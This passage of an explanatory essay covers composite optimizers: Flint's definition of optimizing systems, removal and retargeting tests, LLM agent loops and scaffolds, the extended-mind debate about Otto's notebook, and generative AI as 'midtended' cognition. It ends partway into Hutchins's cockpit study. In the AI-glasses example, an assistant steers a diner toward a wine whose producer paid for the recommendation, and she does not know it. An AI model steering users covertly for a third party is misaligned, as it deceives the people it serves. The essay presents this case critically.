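# Composite optimizers: where to draw the boundary when people, tools and AI models steer together

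## Optimizing systems, and the question of which part does the optimizing

A composite optimizer is a system that reliably reaches a goal although no single part does all the steering. Examples include a person who relies on a notebook for addresses, a flight crew with its instruments, a doctor who works with an AI assistant, and a language model running inside software that lets it open files and send messages. The term is a label of convenience, and the fields that study these systems mostly work separately. Philosophers of mind argue over whether a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. AI researchers argue over whether to credit a test score to a trained network alone or to the network and the software around it. Courts divide the blame for a crash between a driver and the company that built the car's driving assistant.

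Each of these disputes is about where to draw a boundary. The notebook is a tool if we draw the boundary around the person alone, but part of the system that finds the address if we draw it around both. The choice matters because people assign goals, abilities and duties to whatever they take to be the actor. An attempt to define optimization provides a common vocabulary for these cases.

### A definition without an optimizer

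In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds the input that minimizes or maximizes a function. Engineers also use "optimization" for making a nail factory produce more nails per dollar. In the essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), asks what the two activities share. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of configurations (the *target set*) from any starting point within a larger set (the *basin of attraction*), and that keeps this tendency when disturbed along the way. The definition doesn't require a separate agent or mind. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it.

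Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It holds a current estimate, x, and works to make the function (x² − 2)² as small as possible; the function is zero exactly when x² = 2. At each step the program computes the slope of the function at x, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a small distance downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

From x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004 and the one after that is about 1.008. After enough steps of this procedure, called gradient descent, the estimate settles at 1.41421. Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall back to 1.41421. Most software does not recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or send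 the wrong page.

The basin of attraction for the code Flint prints is smaller than he says. He takes it to be every number that the variable can hold, but an estimate of −1 moves to minus the square root of two, the function's other minimum. At 0 the slope is zero, and the program stops at once with a wrong answer. Beyond about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the estimate diverges. Any estimate from just above 0 to about 15.8 does return to the right root. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin has an edge and that a system outside it no longer moves towards its old target.

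His second example is a sealed chamber containing a team of builders, their food and sleeping quarters, a power source, materials, a blueprint, and instructions and incentives good enough to get them building. Left alone, the contents of the chamber move towards a configuration that includes a house matching the blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders rebuild them the next day. The missing walls correspond to the overwritten number. Recovery has a limit here too, since no house will appear if a disturbance kills all the builders.

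A billiard table fails the same standard, because moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite also fails it, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

The definition does not easily cover a program that solves its problem in a single algebraic step. Such a program optimizes in the textbook sense, but it has no running estimate for anyone to disturb. This limitation matters little for systems that work towards a goal over minutes or months, as composite systems nearly always do.

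### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint grades optimizing systems on three measures. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb without being diverted, and how large a disturbance of each kind it can absorb. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If a robot is there to get the ball to the bottom, the barrier matters much less, because the robot can lift the ball over it. There are many intermediate cases between the ball alone and the ball with a clever robot, so Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree.

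*Duality* is the extent to which a system can be split into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that is optimized. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is highly dualistic. The two parts also respond differently to interference. If someone shifts the vase, the robot can fetch it from its new position, but a tiny fault in the robot's circuits may stop the whole process.

Flint's contrasting case is a tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on a side. The tree moves towards a target set, the many arrangements in which it is fully grown, and it recovers from losing leaves and branches and even from being cut at the base of the trunk. Yet nothing in the cube acts on the tree as the robot acts on the vase. Natural selection explains how such a seed came to exist, but it is not an object in the cube that drives this tree's growth. The DNA is a better candidate, but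 Flint rejects it too. Every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and no copy does anything without the cell that reads it and the roots and leaves that keep the cell alive.

A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a new target without making it worse at reaching targets. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells is enough to make it move the vase somewhere else just as reliably. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. The tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require rewriting the genes in all of its cells at once. The square-root program is similar to the robot, since replacing the 2 inside the brackets of its slope formula with a 3 makes the estimate converge on the square root of three.

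### Measuring the result instead

An older measure starts from the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to judge an optimizing process by how small a target it hits. One ranks all possible outcomes in the agent's order of preference, counts those that are at least as good as what actually happened, and compares that count with the total:

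optimization power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has hit a target of two in eight, which counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits. Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (2008) gives the example that 20 bits are enough to hit a target of one in a million. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, one uses the probability of doing at least as well without any optimization instead of the count.

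Flint points to two differences between his approach and Yudkowsky's. He looks at whether the system returns to its course after a disturbance, while Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the end state is. Flint also doesn't assume that the system divides into a mind and its surroundings. The second difference matters more for composite systems, because Yudkowsky's measure can't be calculated until someone specifies whose preferences rank the outcomes. In the building site example, a house that matches the blueprint is a rare and excellent result by the client's ranking, so it scores many bits, but it may score almost none by the ranking of a builder who wants full pay for very little work.

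When an agent's preferences are unknown, Yudkowsky's method is to use some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and some to infer how powerful it is. The observer keeps the combined hypothesis only if it predicts later events well enough to justify its added complexity. This may settle what a given agent wants. In principle, the same method could also compare different ways of drawing the agent's boundary, but neither post works that out. A comment under *Optimization*, apparently by Yudkowsky, acknowledges the problem. It says that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as several crews, which is one reason he prefers to speak of "optimization processes" rather than an "optimizer".

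A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out a related weakness. If one button brings about the world the agent most prefers and another delivers a taco, pressing the first earns far more bits, even though it is no harder to do. The measure credits those bits to the person who pressed the button, although whoever wired it up did nearly all the work. A person with a powerful tool may likewise get a high score mostly because of the work that went into the tool.

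### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, another contributor to the alignment debate, proposed two cases that challenge definitions based on results, and Flint addresses both. The first, which Filan credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and the arrangements with every molecule inside are a tiny fraction of those the molecules could otherwise take. If an unusual outcome were enough, the cap would count as an optimizer, which is absurd. Flint's definition excludes it because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The system also doesn't recover from disturbance, since nothing draws a molecule back in if someone puts it outside the bottle.

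The second case is harder. A woman works to make money. If her liver failed, she could not keep working, and her bank balance would be much lower. The liver therefore greatly affects an outcome that ranks high in somebody's preferences. Is it an optimizer of her income?

Flint agrees that the woman and the economy around her form an optimizing system, and a fairly robust one, since she can get around many obstacles to earning money. He also agrees that the liver is necessary to it. But he rejects the further question of whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing, because he thinks such questions generally have no answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true engine of locomotion because the car will not move without it. He suggests giving up the notion of an optimizer and asking only whether the whole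 is an optimizing system.

The advice to attribute the optimizing to the whole system seems right for the tree, and it handles the liver without an ad hoc exception, but it is too sweeping as a general policy. The robot in Flint's own example is easy to identify as a separate part, and a measure of duality would be of little use if every system scored zero. People who deal with a mixed system also need to know which part to repair, which to instruct and which to monitor, and attributing the optimizing to the whole does not help them much with that.

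### Two tests for a part

Two simple tests win back some of this ground. They grow out of Flint's measures, though the names are not his. In the *removal test*, one takes a part away and sees whether the system still reaches its target. If it fails, the system needs that part. In the *retargeting test*, one changes a part slightly and sees whether the system now pursues a different target equally well. If it does, the part holds the goal. (A third, the adaptation test, changes what actions lead to and looks for a change of policy.)

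Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) contains a forerunner of the removal test. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some starting patterns reliably produce others; a "glider gun", for example, keeps sending out small shapes that travel across the board. Altair proposes changing some of the cells and running the game again. If the result collapses, the optimizer is located in those cells. But as he notices, a part can also seem essential merely because interfering with it does damage elsewhere. Switching on a few cells in an empty corner might launch a stray shape that flies across the board and destroys the gun. The corner had to stay empty for the gun to survive, but Altair would not call it part of the optimizer.

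The test can also err the other way. A tree keeps growing after losing any single cell, even though it is made entirely of cells. Removing parts one at a time shows nothing when they can stand in for one another.

The liver passes the removal test but fails the retargeting test, which is why both are needed. Changing how fast its enzymes work may make the woman feel better or worse, or too ill to work, but it won't make her pursue a smaller bank balance or a seat in parliament with the skill she used to put into earning. If her liver is damaged, she will look for a doctor, but this serves the goal she already had of staying alive. Nobody could choose a new aim for her by altering her liver, whereas a persuasive friend might change her mind about what to do with her life and leave her just as capable.

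The two tests pick out different parts of the building site. Without the builders, no house goes up. But if someone redraws one line on the blueprint so that the kitchen faces south, the same crew will build the altered house just as dependably, and will restore the altered wall if an intruder removes it. By the retargeting test, the blueprint holds the goal, or at least this piece of it, even though it cannot build anything. The robot's memory cells are in the same position, and Flint warns against treating them as the true engine, because they do nothing without the machinery that carries out what they encode. The retargeting test finds where the target can be set, but it does not identify who or what does the work.

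Both tests depend on choices the tester makes beforehand about what belongs to the system and what counts as its target. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes this point. It argues that deciding whether something is an agent requires committing to four things: a boundary, a reference such as a set of causal variables for judging whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling when it meaningfully pursues a goal, and a view of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. It also holds that nearly every agent admits many plausible boundaries. For example, if a surgeon removes half of a healthy liver, it will grow back to roughly its former size, which is the sort of recovery Flint's definition describes. The liver is therefore at the centre of an optimizing system if we draw the boundary around the body and take "a liver of normal size" as the target. But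 if we include the economy and make a bank balance the target, the liver is only one of the things the woman needs.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, and that finding a goal in a system shows only how well a formal model fits it. The liver case does not support quite so strong a conclusion. Two people cannot determine the boundary from the physics, but once they have agreed on a boundary and a target, the retargeting test should give them both the same result, and that result may surprise them.

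### One turn of an agent loop

Several of the cases involve language models, which are less familiar than builders and walls. A *model* here is a trained neural network that turns input text into output text. Its *weights* are the numbers, billions in a large model, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

Such a network produces only text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation, that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model can produce a *tool call*, which is output in a fixed format that names an operation and gives the details needed to carry it out. Other software reads the call, performs the operation and returns the result to the model as text.

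*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one turn of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The Codex software first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders Codex may change and when it should ask the user for permission, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. A server converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for items in the model's vocabulary, and runs the model on them.

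In Bolin's example, the model first outputs a tool call requesting the command that displays the README. Codex runs the command, adds the request and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt through the model again. The next output may be another tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds. The turn ends when the model instead produces an ordinary message to the user, which in this example reports a new diagram.

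The memory in this arrangement is outside the model. Codex sends the entire conversation again with every request. The server offers an option that would reduce this repetition, but OpenAI's engineers leave it unused, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want their data stored. The context window also limits how many tokens one call can take in and produce. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. At the fiftieth step, the model therefore works from whatever the surrounding software has kept.

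Engineers have no settled name for that software. Bolin calls it the agent or the "harness". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide it into a harness, which keeps the loop going and translates between the model and the outside world, and a scaffold, which adds particular tools and modules such as memory. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for everything that runs afterwards. Below, *scaffold* means all the software around a model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and a loop of action, and "harness" appears only where a source uses it.

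A model in its scaffold can meet Flint's definition, within limits. If a command fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, and the model may try something else in its next tool call. According to Reid and colleagues, this loop of planning, acting and observing is what makes a system an agent. They add that such agents can lose track of a long task and can react to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so their basin of attraction is smaller than an experienced building crew's.

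By the removal test, the system needs both components. The request to display the README is only text without the scaffold to open the file, and nothing chooses the commands without the model. The two are not fully independent, however, because training can shape a model to fit particular tools. Anthropic reports that it has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain standard tools, and that Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools for the same job. Some of the skill that a user sees therefore depends on the match between weights and scaffold, and would shrink if either changed.

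### Goal, capability and oversight

Someone who asks which part of such a system is "really" in charge may be asking whose goal it serves, whose capability it relies on, or who is responsible for overseeing it. On an ordinary building site, these are different people. The client decided what the house should look like, but the ability to build it belongs to the crew with its tools and materials. One can study that ability by taking away a crane or a carpenter and seeing what the rest can still do.

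Oversight means watching what a system does, with the power and the duty to stop or correct it. On the building site, this may be the job of an inspector who neither chose the house nor knows how to lay bricks. The removal and retargeting tests can help show whether she has the power, for instance whether work stops when she says so, but not whether she has the duty, which comes from a contract, an employer or a law. The answers are less clear for Codex and its README. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the dispositions the model acquired in training may all affect the loop's target, and nothing in the loop determines who has to check the diagram.

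## A person and a notebook: the extended-mind argument about Otto

A man and the notebook where he keeps addresses he can't remember form one of the simplest composite optimizers. Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the notebook is part of his mind, and philosophers have argued about the case since. Their *extended-mind thesis* is that thinking, and some mental states such as beliefs, can consist partly of things outside the body. This is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that notebooks help people think. If the thesis is true, the ability to find an address belongs to the man and his notebook together, rather than to a man using a tool.

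### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with three ways of judging whether a shape on a computer screen will fit into a socket. In the first, a person rotates the shape in her mind. In the second, she can also press a button that rotates the image on the screen. In the third, set in the future, an implant in her brain rotates the shape as fast as the computer would. They think the implant's work is clearly part of her thinking. The button starts the same sort of computation, differing only in that it happens outside her skull. They argue that excluding it for that reason would assume the answer, since the dispute is about whether the skull matters.

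The mental and on-screen versions come from the computer game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose 1994 study the article cites, calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Turning it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to put it in place. They call this an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world to make a problem easier to think about. Filling a hole in a dam with cement is a pragmatic action, because the physical change is the only goal.

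Clark and Chalmers draw from these cases what later writers call the *parity principle*. They claim that part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it works as a process that we would readily count as part of her thinking if it happened in her head.

The Tetris example supports this less firmly than it seems to. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, a reply to the article, points out that turning a shape in the mind is a conscious process, while an image on a screen is not itself anyone's experience. A games console running inside a player's skull would not be thinking just because it was there. The example works only if we compare the causes of the player's conscious picture of the game, which are an internal display in one case and the screen in the other.

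### Inga and Otto

The better-known example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it. Philosophers call a belief *occurrent* while a person is conscious of it and *standing* while it is stored and ready for use. Most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs.

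Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks things up when he needs them. He hears of the same exhibition, decides to go, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. The argument that he had a standing belief too runs roughly as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address.
2. Her stored information was a belief because of the role it played. It was available when she needed it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walked.
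3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him.
4. Whether information is inside or outside the body does not by itself decide whether it is a belief.
5. Therefore Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.
6. The entry was part of what made up this belief, so part of Otto's mind was outside his body.

Step 4 is the parity principle applied to beliefs. Step 3 needs support, since Otto could also have gone to 53rd Street after consulting a guidebook once. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of the notebook. When it might be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he finds. The information is also there because he consciously accepted it earlier. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that a belief requires this last feature, because people may acquire beliefs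 through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote in his notebook, by mistake, that the museum is on 51st Street. When he wants to visit the museum, he walks to 51st Street. If we explain his walk in the usual way, by what he wanted and believed, the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

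An opponent can say instead that Otto believes only that the museum is at whatever address is in his notebook, and add that the address written there is 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and that nobody adds such a step for Inga's memory. How pointless the step is depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who only wants to predict where Twin Otto will walk can leave the notebook out. But if his daughter finds him lost on 51st Street, it will help her to know that the mistake is in the notebook, where she can correct it.

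### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. They point out that nerve cells make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles.

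The charge has some basis. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of a coupled system will lower the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. The working woman's liver also passed this removal test. A drop in competence shows that Otto needs the notebook, but not that the notebook is part of his mind.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, which attributes most of the dispute to misunderstandings that hide a couple of real disagreements. Richard Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, a collection named after the original article, offers one explanation of the misunderstanding. He argues that the critics attack a version of Clark's view in which influence runs one way, as when a diary prompts its owner to remember an appointment. The version Clark defends involves influence in both directions, so that what happens in the brain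 and what happens outside it keep affecting each other. Clark's example is a dancer, whose posture affects her nervous system and is affected by it, and who responds to a partner who is responding to her.

Appealing to two-way influence does not answer the objection either. The dancers affect each other constantly, but that alone hardly makes either one part of the other's mind. Menary grants that some coupled systems may not be cognitive, which is why he thinks the parity principle is also needed. Otto's notebook is also a poor example of continuous mutual influence, since it lies unchanged in his pocket most of the day.

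A better answer is that the numbered argument bases membership on the entry playing the role of a standing belief, not directly on coupling. Close coupling matters because the entry couldn't play that role without it. A pencil doesn't play that role, because it leaves marks on paper but stores no answer that the mathematician could rely on later.

Adams and Aizawa also attack this claim about the entry's role. They think we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process count as thinking, and they propose that thinking must involve content that is not *derived*. A stop sign has derived content because it means "stop" by agreement. A thought about a tree, in their view, gets its meaning from some natural relation that requires no agreement. The ink in Otto's notebook has derived content, as the stop sign does.

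Clark's counterexample is a person who solves a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, whose overlap stands for what two sets have in common. The overlap's meaning is conventional, but the picturing is plainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention fixes what circles on paper mean, and that a mental image of them may get its meaning in another way. Nobody had mental images of cars before cars existed, but it doesn't follow that those images get their meaning from a convention.

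They may be right about the circles, but their condition alone does not exclude the notebook. It excludes only processes with no underived content, and they say explicitly that not every part of a thinking process needs such content. Otto has many ordinary thoughts as he looks up an address and sets off, so the process as a whole has some underived content.

Their argument therefore depends mostly on the further claim that, as far as the evidence goes, brains process information in ways that tools, and combinations of brains and tools, do not. In support, they say that devices such as DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers cannot process language as a brain can, or recognize faces in varied conditions. Phones now recognize their owners' faces, and computers run language models. These two abilities therefore no longer illustrate the difference, though this does not show that the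 machines work as brains do.

### Embedded or extended

The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that people rely heavily on things around them but denies that these things become parts of their minds. On this *embedded* view, Otto's thinking happens inside him but depends on a notebook outside him. According to the overview *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, both sides study how people use their surroundings, but only the extended view counts some of those surroundings as literal parts of the mind. In a 2004 paper that Menary quotes, Rupert argued that notes and memories differ so much that they are distinct kinds of thing.

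Michael Wheeler's *In Search of Clarity about Parity* (2011) describes some of the differences critics have in mind. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than its middle. They remember pairs of items better if they made up the connection themselves, and pairs they learned earlier interfere with new ones. None of this should hold for a list of twenty names in a notebook, where the tenth is as easy to read as the first.

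Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, makes a newer version of the objection. It draws on accounts of memory as *reconstructive*, in which the brain partly rebuilds the past rather than simply reading out a record. Popple agrees with Clark and Chalmers that causal role, not location, determines what is mental, but concludes that the notebook fails by that standard.

Defenders of the argument reply that these differences are too fine to matter. As Wheeler explains, to apply the parity principle we imagine that something in the head did exactly what the notebook does, and ask whether we would call it part of the person's memory. The notebook doesn't have to work like a human brain. Clark describes this as a "veil of metabolic ignorance". If a woman were born with a memory that stored the middle of a list as well as its ends, nobody would say that she had no memory. Clark and Chalmers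 imagine Inga's friend Lucy, who has only a slow connection to her biological memory and still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

Still, some differences must matter. Wheeler says that a mechanism that can't store and retrieve information to suit the context wouldn't be memory, wherever it was. He therefore wants a scientific account of cognition that doesn't mention location, so that we could judge inner and outer processes by the same standard. Clark prefers to rely on our ordinary sense of what counts as mental, because he suspects that the mechanisms of the mind are too varied for a single theory. Wheeler answers that people ordinarily assume minds are inside the skin, so their sense of what counts as mental isn't a neutral standard.

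Wheeler has the stronger case here, because without an independent standard the parity principle can just as well be reversed. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* states the reversed version, that if we would refuse to call a process mental outside the head, then it is not mental inside the head either. We don't ordinarily call an address stored on paper mental, so by this principle Inga had no belief about the museum until she consciously thought of it, and only conscious states are mental. Clark and Chalmers foresaw this position and called it extreme, though perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has a belief. The paper argues that nobody can choose between the two principles without having already decided whether minds can extend, and it does not claim that the reversed one is correct.

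Whichever of these views is right, Otto can find the museum with his notebook and probably can't without it.

### How far the mind spreads

If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, are the public library, his wife and the Internet part of it too? Clark and Chalmers use their four features to set a limit, but they accept that it is blurred, so some cases may have no definite answer. A guidebook that someone consults once is not part of that person's mind. A personal organizer such as a Filofax may be, if its owner rarely acts without it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers wrote that the Internet would probably lack several of the features unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

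Other people can qualify too. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. At tournaments his wife, who almost always did, recognized people for him.

They also extend the conclusion from the mind to the self. They argue that Otto is best seen as a system made up of an organism and its outside resources, and that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. An embedded theorist can agree that burning Otto's notebook would gravely harm him, because people can be harmed through the things they depend on, but the burning would injure Otto himself only if the extended view is right.

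The first three conditions exclude much less now than they did in 1998. A person who carries a phone all day, looks things up within seconds and seldom doubts the first result meets them for much of the Internet. Only the requirement of earlier acceptance, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of, still excludes pages he has never seen. Without it, he would have beliefs about thousands of subjects he has never heard of. This seems a good enough reason to keep the requirement, even if it wrongly excludes a few beliefs that people pick up without noticing.

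### Which entries hold a goal

The debate has mostly been about beliefs rather than desires. In the original story, Otto's desire to see the exhibition is conscious and in his head, and the notebook supplies only the address. The nearest thing to a desire outside the body is a waiter's knowledge of what a regular customer likes to eat. The retargeting test takes the question of desire further by looking for a small change that gives a system a new target.

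Suppose Otto's notebook also has a page for each day's errands, and last night he wrote "go to the museum" on today's page. By morning he has forgotten the exhibition and relies on the page. A prankster changes the museum's address in the notebook from 53rd Street to 51st Street. Otto walks to 51st Street, finds no museum, asks a passer-by, walks two blocks further and corrects the entry. If his target had been a spot on 51st Street, he would have stopped there. The change made him worse at reaching his target but did not give him a new one, so the address entry holds a belief.

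Now suppose the prankster leaves the address alone and changes the errand to "today: go to the library". Otto looks up the library and goes there as dependably as he would have gone to the museum. If a street is closed, he takes another route. Nothing he sees at the library will suggest that he is in the wrong place. By the retargeting test, the errand line holds a goal, at least for the day.

Someone might object that the errand is also a belief, about what Otto decided last night. His goal would then be to carry out his own decisions, and this goal stayed in his head throughout. The prankster has given Otto a new target if we describe the target as the museum, but has only misinformed him if we describe it this broadly.

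Either way, the test shows where someone can change the errand, but not whose errand it is. If Otto found out about the prank, he would presumably cross out the line and go to the museum after all. The fourth condition, earlier acceptance, is what makes an errand Otto's own, so it matters at least as much for goals as for beliefs. Otto also has goals that aren't written on the page. If he found an instruction there to rob a bank, he would probably suspect that someone else had written it.

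A street sign differs from Otto's notebook. Suppose someone swaps the signs for 51st Street and 53rd Street, and Otto, Inga and many other visitors go the wrong way. Like a wrong address in the notebook, the swap changes Otto's route but not his target, so the retargeting test doesn't distinguish the sign from the address. The four conditions do, because Otto doesn't carry the sign with him, he reads it only at that corner, and it wasn't put there as a result of his accepting the information on it. The city put it up for everyone and is responsible for correcting it.

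Some signs can change a person's plans, for example a notice that the museum is closed. But Otto, like Inga, would weigh this news against the other things he wants to do. If he followed every sign without thinking, signs would affect him much as the errand page does.

### A notebook that produces its own entries

Unlike a paper notebook, which contains only what someone has written in it, a language model produces sentences that its user has never seen. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark thinks it is basic to human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognizing this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI.

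The conditions in "The Extended Mind" (1998) do not fit a language model easily. A user can't have previously accepted a sentence that the model has just produced. The condition of automatic trust is also a problem, because language models make mistakes. A user who checks every answer does not meet that condition, and meeting it by checking nothing means accepting the model's errors.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that existing theories do not adequately account for these tools. Most accounts of extended cognition assume that everything purposeful comes from the person. That assumption fits a potter's clay, which affects what she makes but does not anticipate her next movement. A smart tennis racket, however, can anticipate its owner's movement and adjust her stroke. She may feel at one with the racket even though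 part of the stroke is not her doing.

They use the term *midtended cognition* for something between what a person intends from within and what she does with outside materials. In their opening example, a conference speaker says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is "too...", and can't find the next word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", which is the word she wanted, and she finishes the sentence with it. A language model adapted to her emails and papers might have made the same suggestion.

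By their definition, midtention takes place when three things are true:

- a generative system contributes to something that a person is producing;
- its contributions become a constitutive part of her intentional work on it;
- she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result.

The person works in a loop of writing, reading what she has written and revising it. The system works in another loop, adding to a text piece by piece and taking its own output as part of its next input. She has to adopt what the system produces as part of her own work, since it isn't enough for the two loops to run side by side.

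The paper grades such cases on two scales. *Width* is how much of the person's context the system takes into account. In academic writing, this can be just the last word typed, or it can widen to the sentence, the whole draft, the documents she has chosen to cite, and everything she has ever written and read. *Depth* is how finely the contributions of person and machine interlock. At the shallowest level, they exchange finished texts or pictures. Progressively deeper levels involve sentences and paragraphs, single words or notes, letters and small movements, the body, and finally the brain.

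Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the exchange of finished works or complete units a conversation. They reserve "midtention" for exchanges at finer levels, short of the level of the body and brain. By this standard, someone who asks a programming agent for a diagram and receives it complete is having a conversation, however much work the agent did. A programmer who accepts suggested words as she types is closer to midtention.

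They compare this finer exchange to jazz musicians improvising together, but don't regard it as truly social when the partner is a machine, because they hold that generative systems are not autonomous agents. A stop sign has a purpose only because people gave it one. A system trained on traffic data could design a new arrangement of signs, each with this kind of borrowed purpose, and still have no purposes of its own.

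In their most telling example, a diner wearing AI glasses hesitates over a long wine list, and a small speaker in the glasses names a white that suits both her taste and the fish. She orders it. The producer has paid for the recommendation, and two other wines on the list might have suited her equally well.

Under the retargeting test, if one of the other producers pays more, she will presumably order that wine just as smoothly and be just as pleased with it. The aim of finding a fresh white wine to go with fish is still hers, but the choice among the three bottles now depends on a setting in the software. She may feel in either case that she made the choice herself, so she cannot tell from that feeling whose goal the choice served.

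Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo largely accept this. They say that a sense of authorship does not guarantee authenticity, and that a user can't know what else a company has tuned its system for unless the system is open, explainable and properly audited by someone trustworthy. Otto could in principle check his notebook for unfamiliar handwriting, but the diner has nothing comparable to inspect.

Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may reduce students' own cognitive activity. Otto's notebook makes up for an ability he has lost, but a student may rely on a tool before she has acquired the ability at all. The removal test would show this if she took an exam without the tool. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* also looks at students' work with AI, using distributed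 cognition, the study of how people and instruments share a task, without treating any one person as the centre.

*ChatGPT, extended* (2025) puts a language model, Digital Andy, in Otto's position. Digital Andy answers questions about the extended mind using passages that software retrieves from a separate store of Clark's writings, while the model's weights stay the same. The paper asks whether the model and its store together form an extended cognitive or computational system. The argument about Otto cannot settle this, because it is about where a man's beliefs are located when he clearly has them, and it is disputed whether a language model has any. But we can still apply the retargeting test. If someone replaced Clark's writings with those of his critics, the answers would presumably change, but the model would still answer questions from whatever was in the store. In this respect the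 store is more like the museum's address in Otto's notebook than like his errand for the day.

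## A flight crew and its instruments: how a cockpit remembers landing speeds

Unlike the system of Otto and his notebook, an airliner's cockpit has no single person at its centre. Two pilots, their instruments and a booklet of printed cards together keep the aircraft at safe speeds as it descends to the runway. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins uses this task in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) to argue that a memory can belong to a cockpit as a whole. Hutchins is a pilot and had watched more than 100 flights from airline cockpits. His account is stylized, based on an airline's manual for a mid-sized jet, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, rather than on a particular flight.

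### Why the right speed varies

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. If the aircraft flies too slowly, the wings stall, meaning they abruptly lose lift, and the aircraft drops. To fly slowly and safely, the crew extend slats from the front edge of each wing and flaps from the back edge. These make the wing larger and more curved, and each setting has its own minimum safe speed. The crew can't extend everything early, because fast air puts a heavy load on the flaps, so they have to extend the slats and flaps in stages as the aircraft slows.

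The landing speed is a compromise, because a faster aircraft is easier to control in the air but needs more runway to stop.

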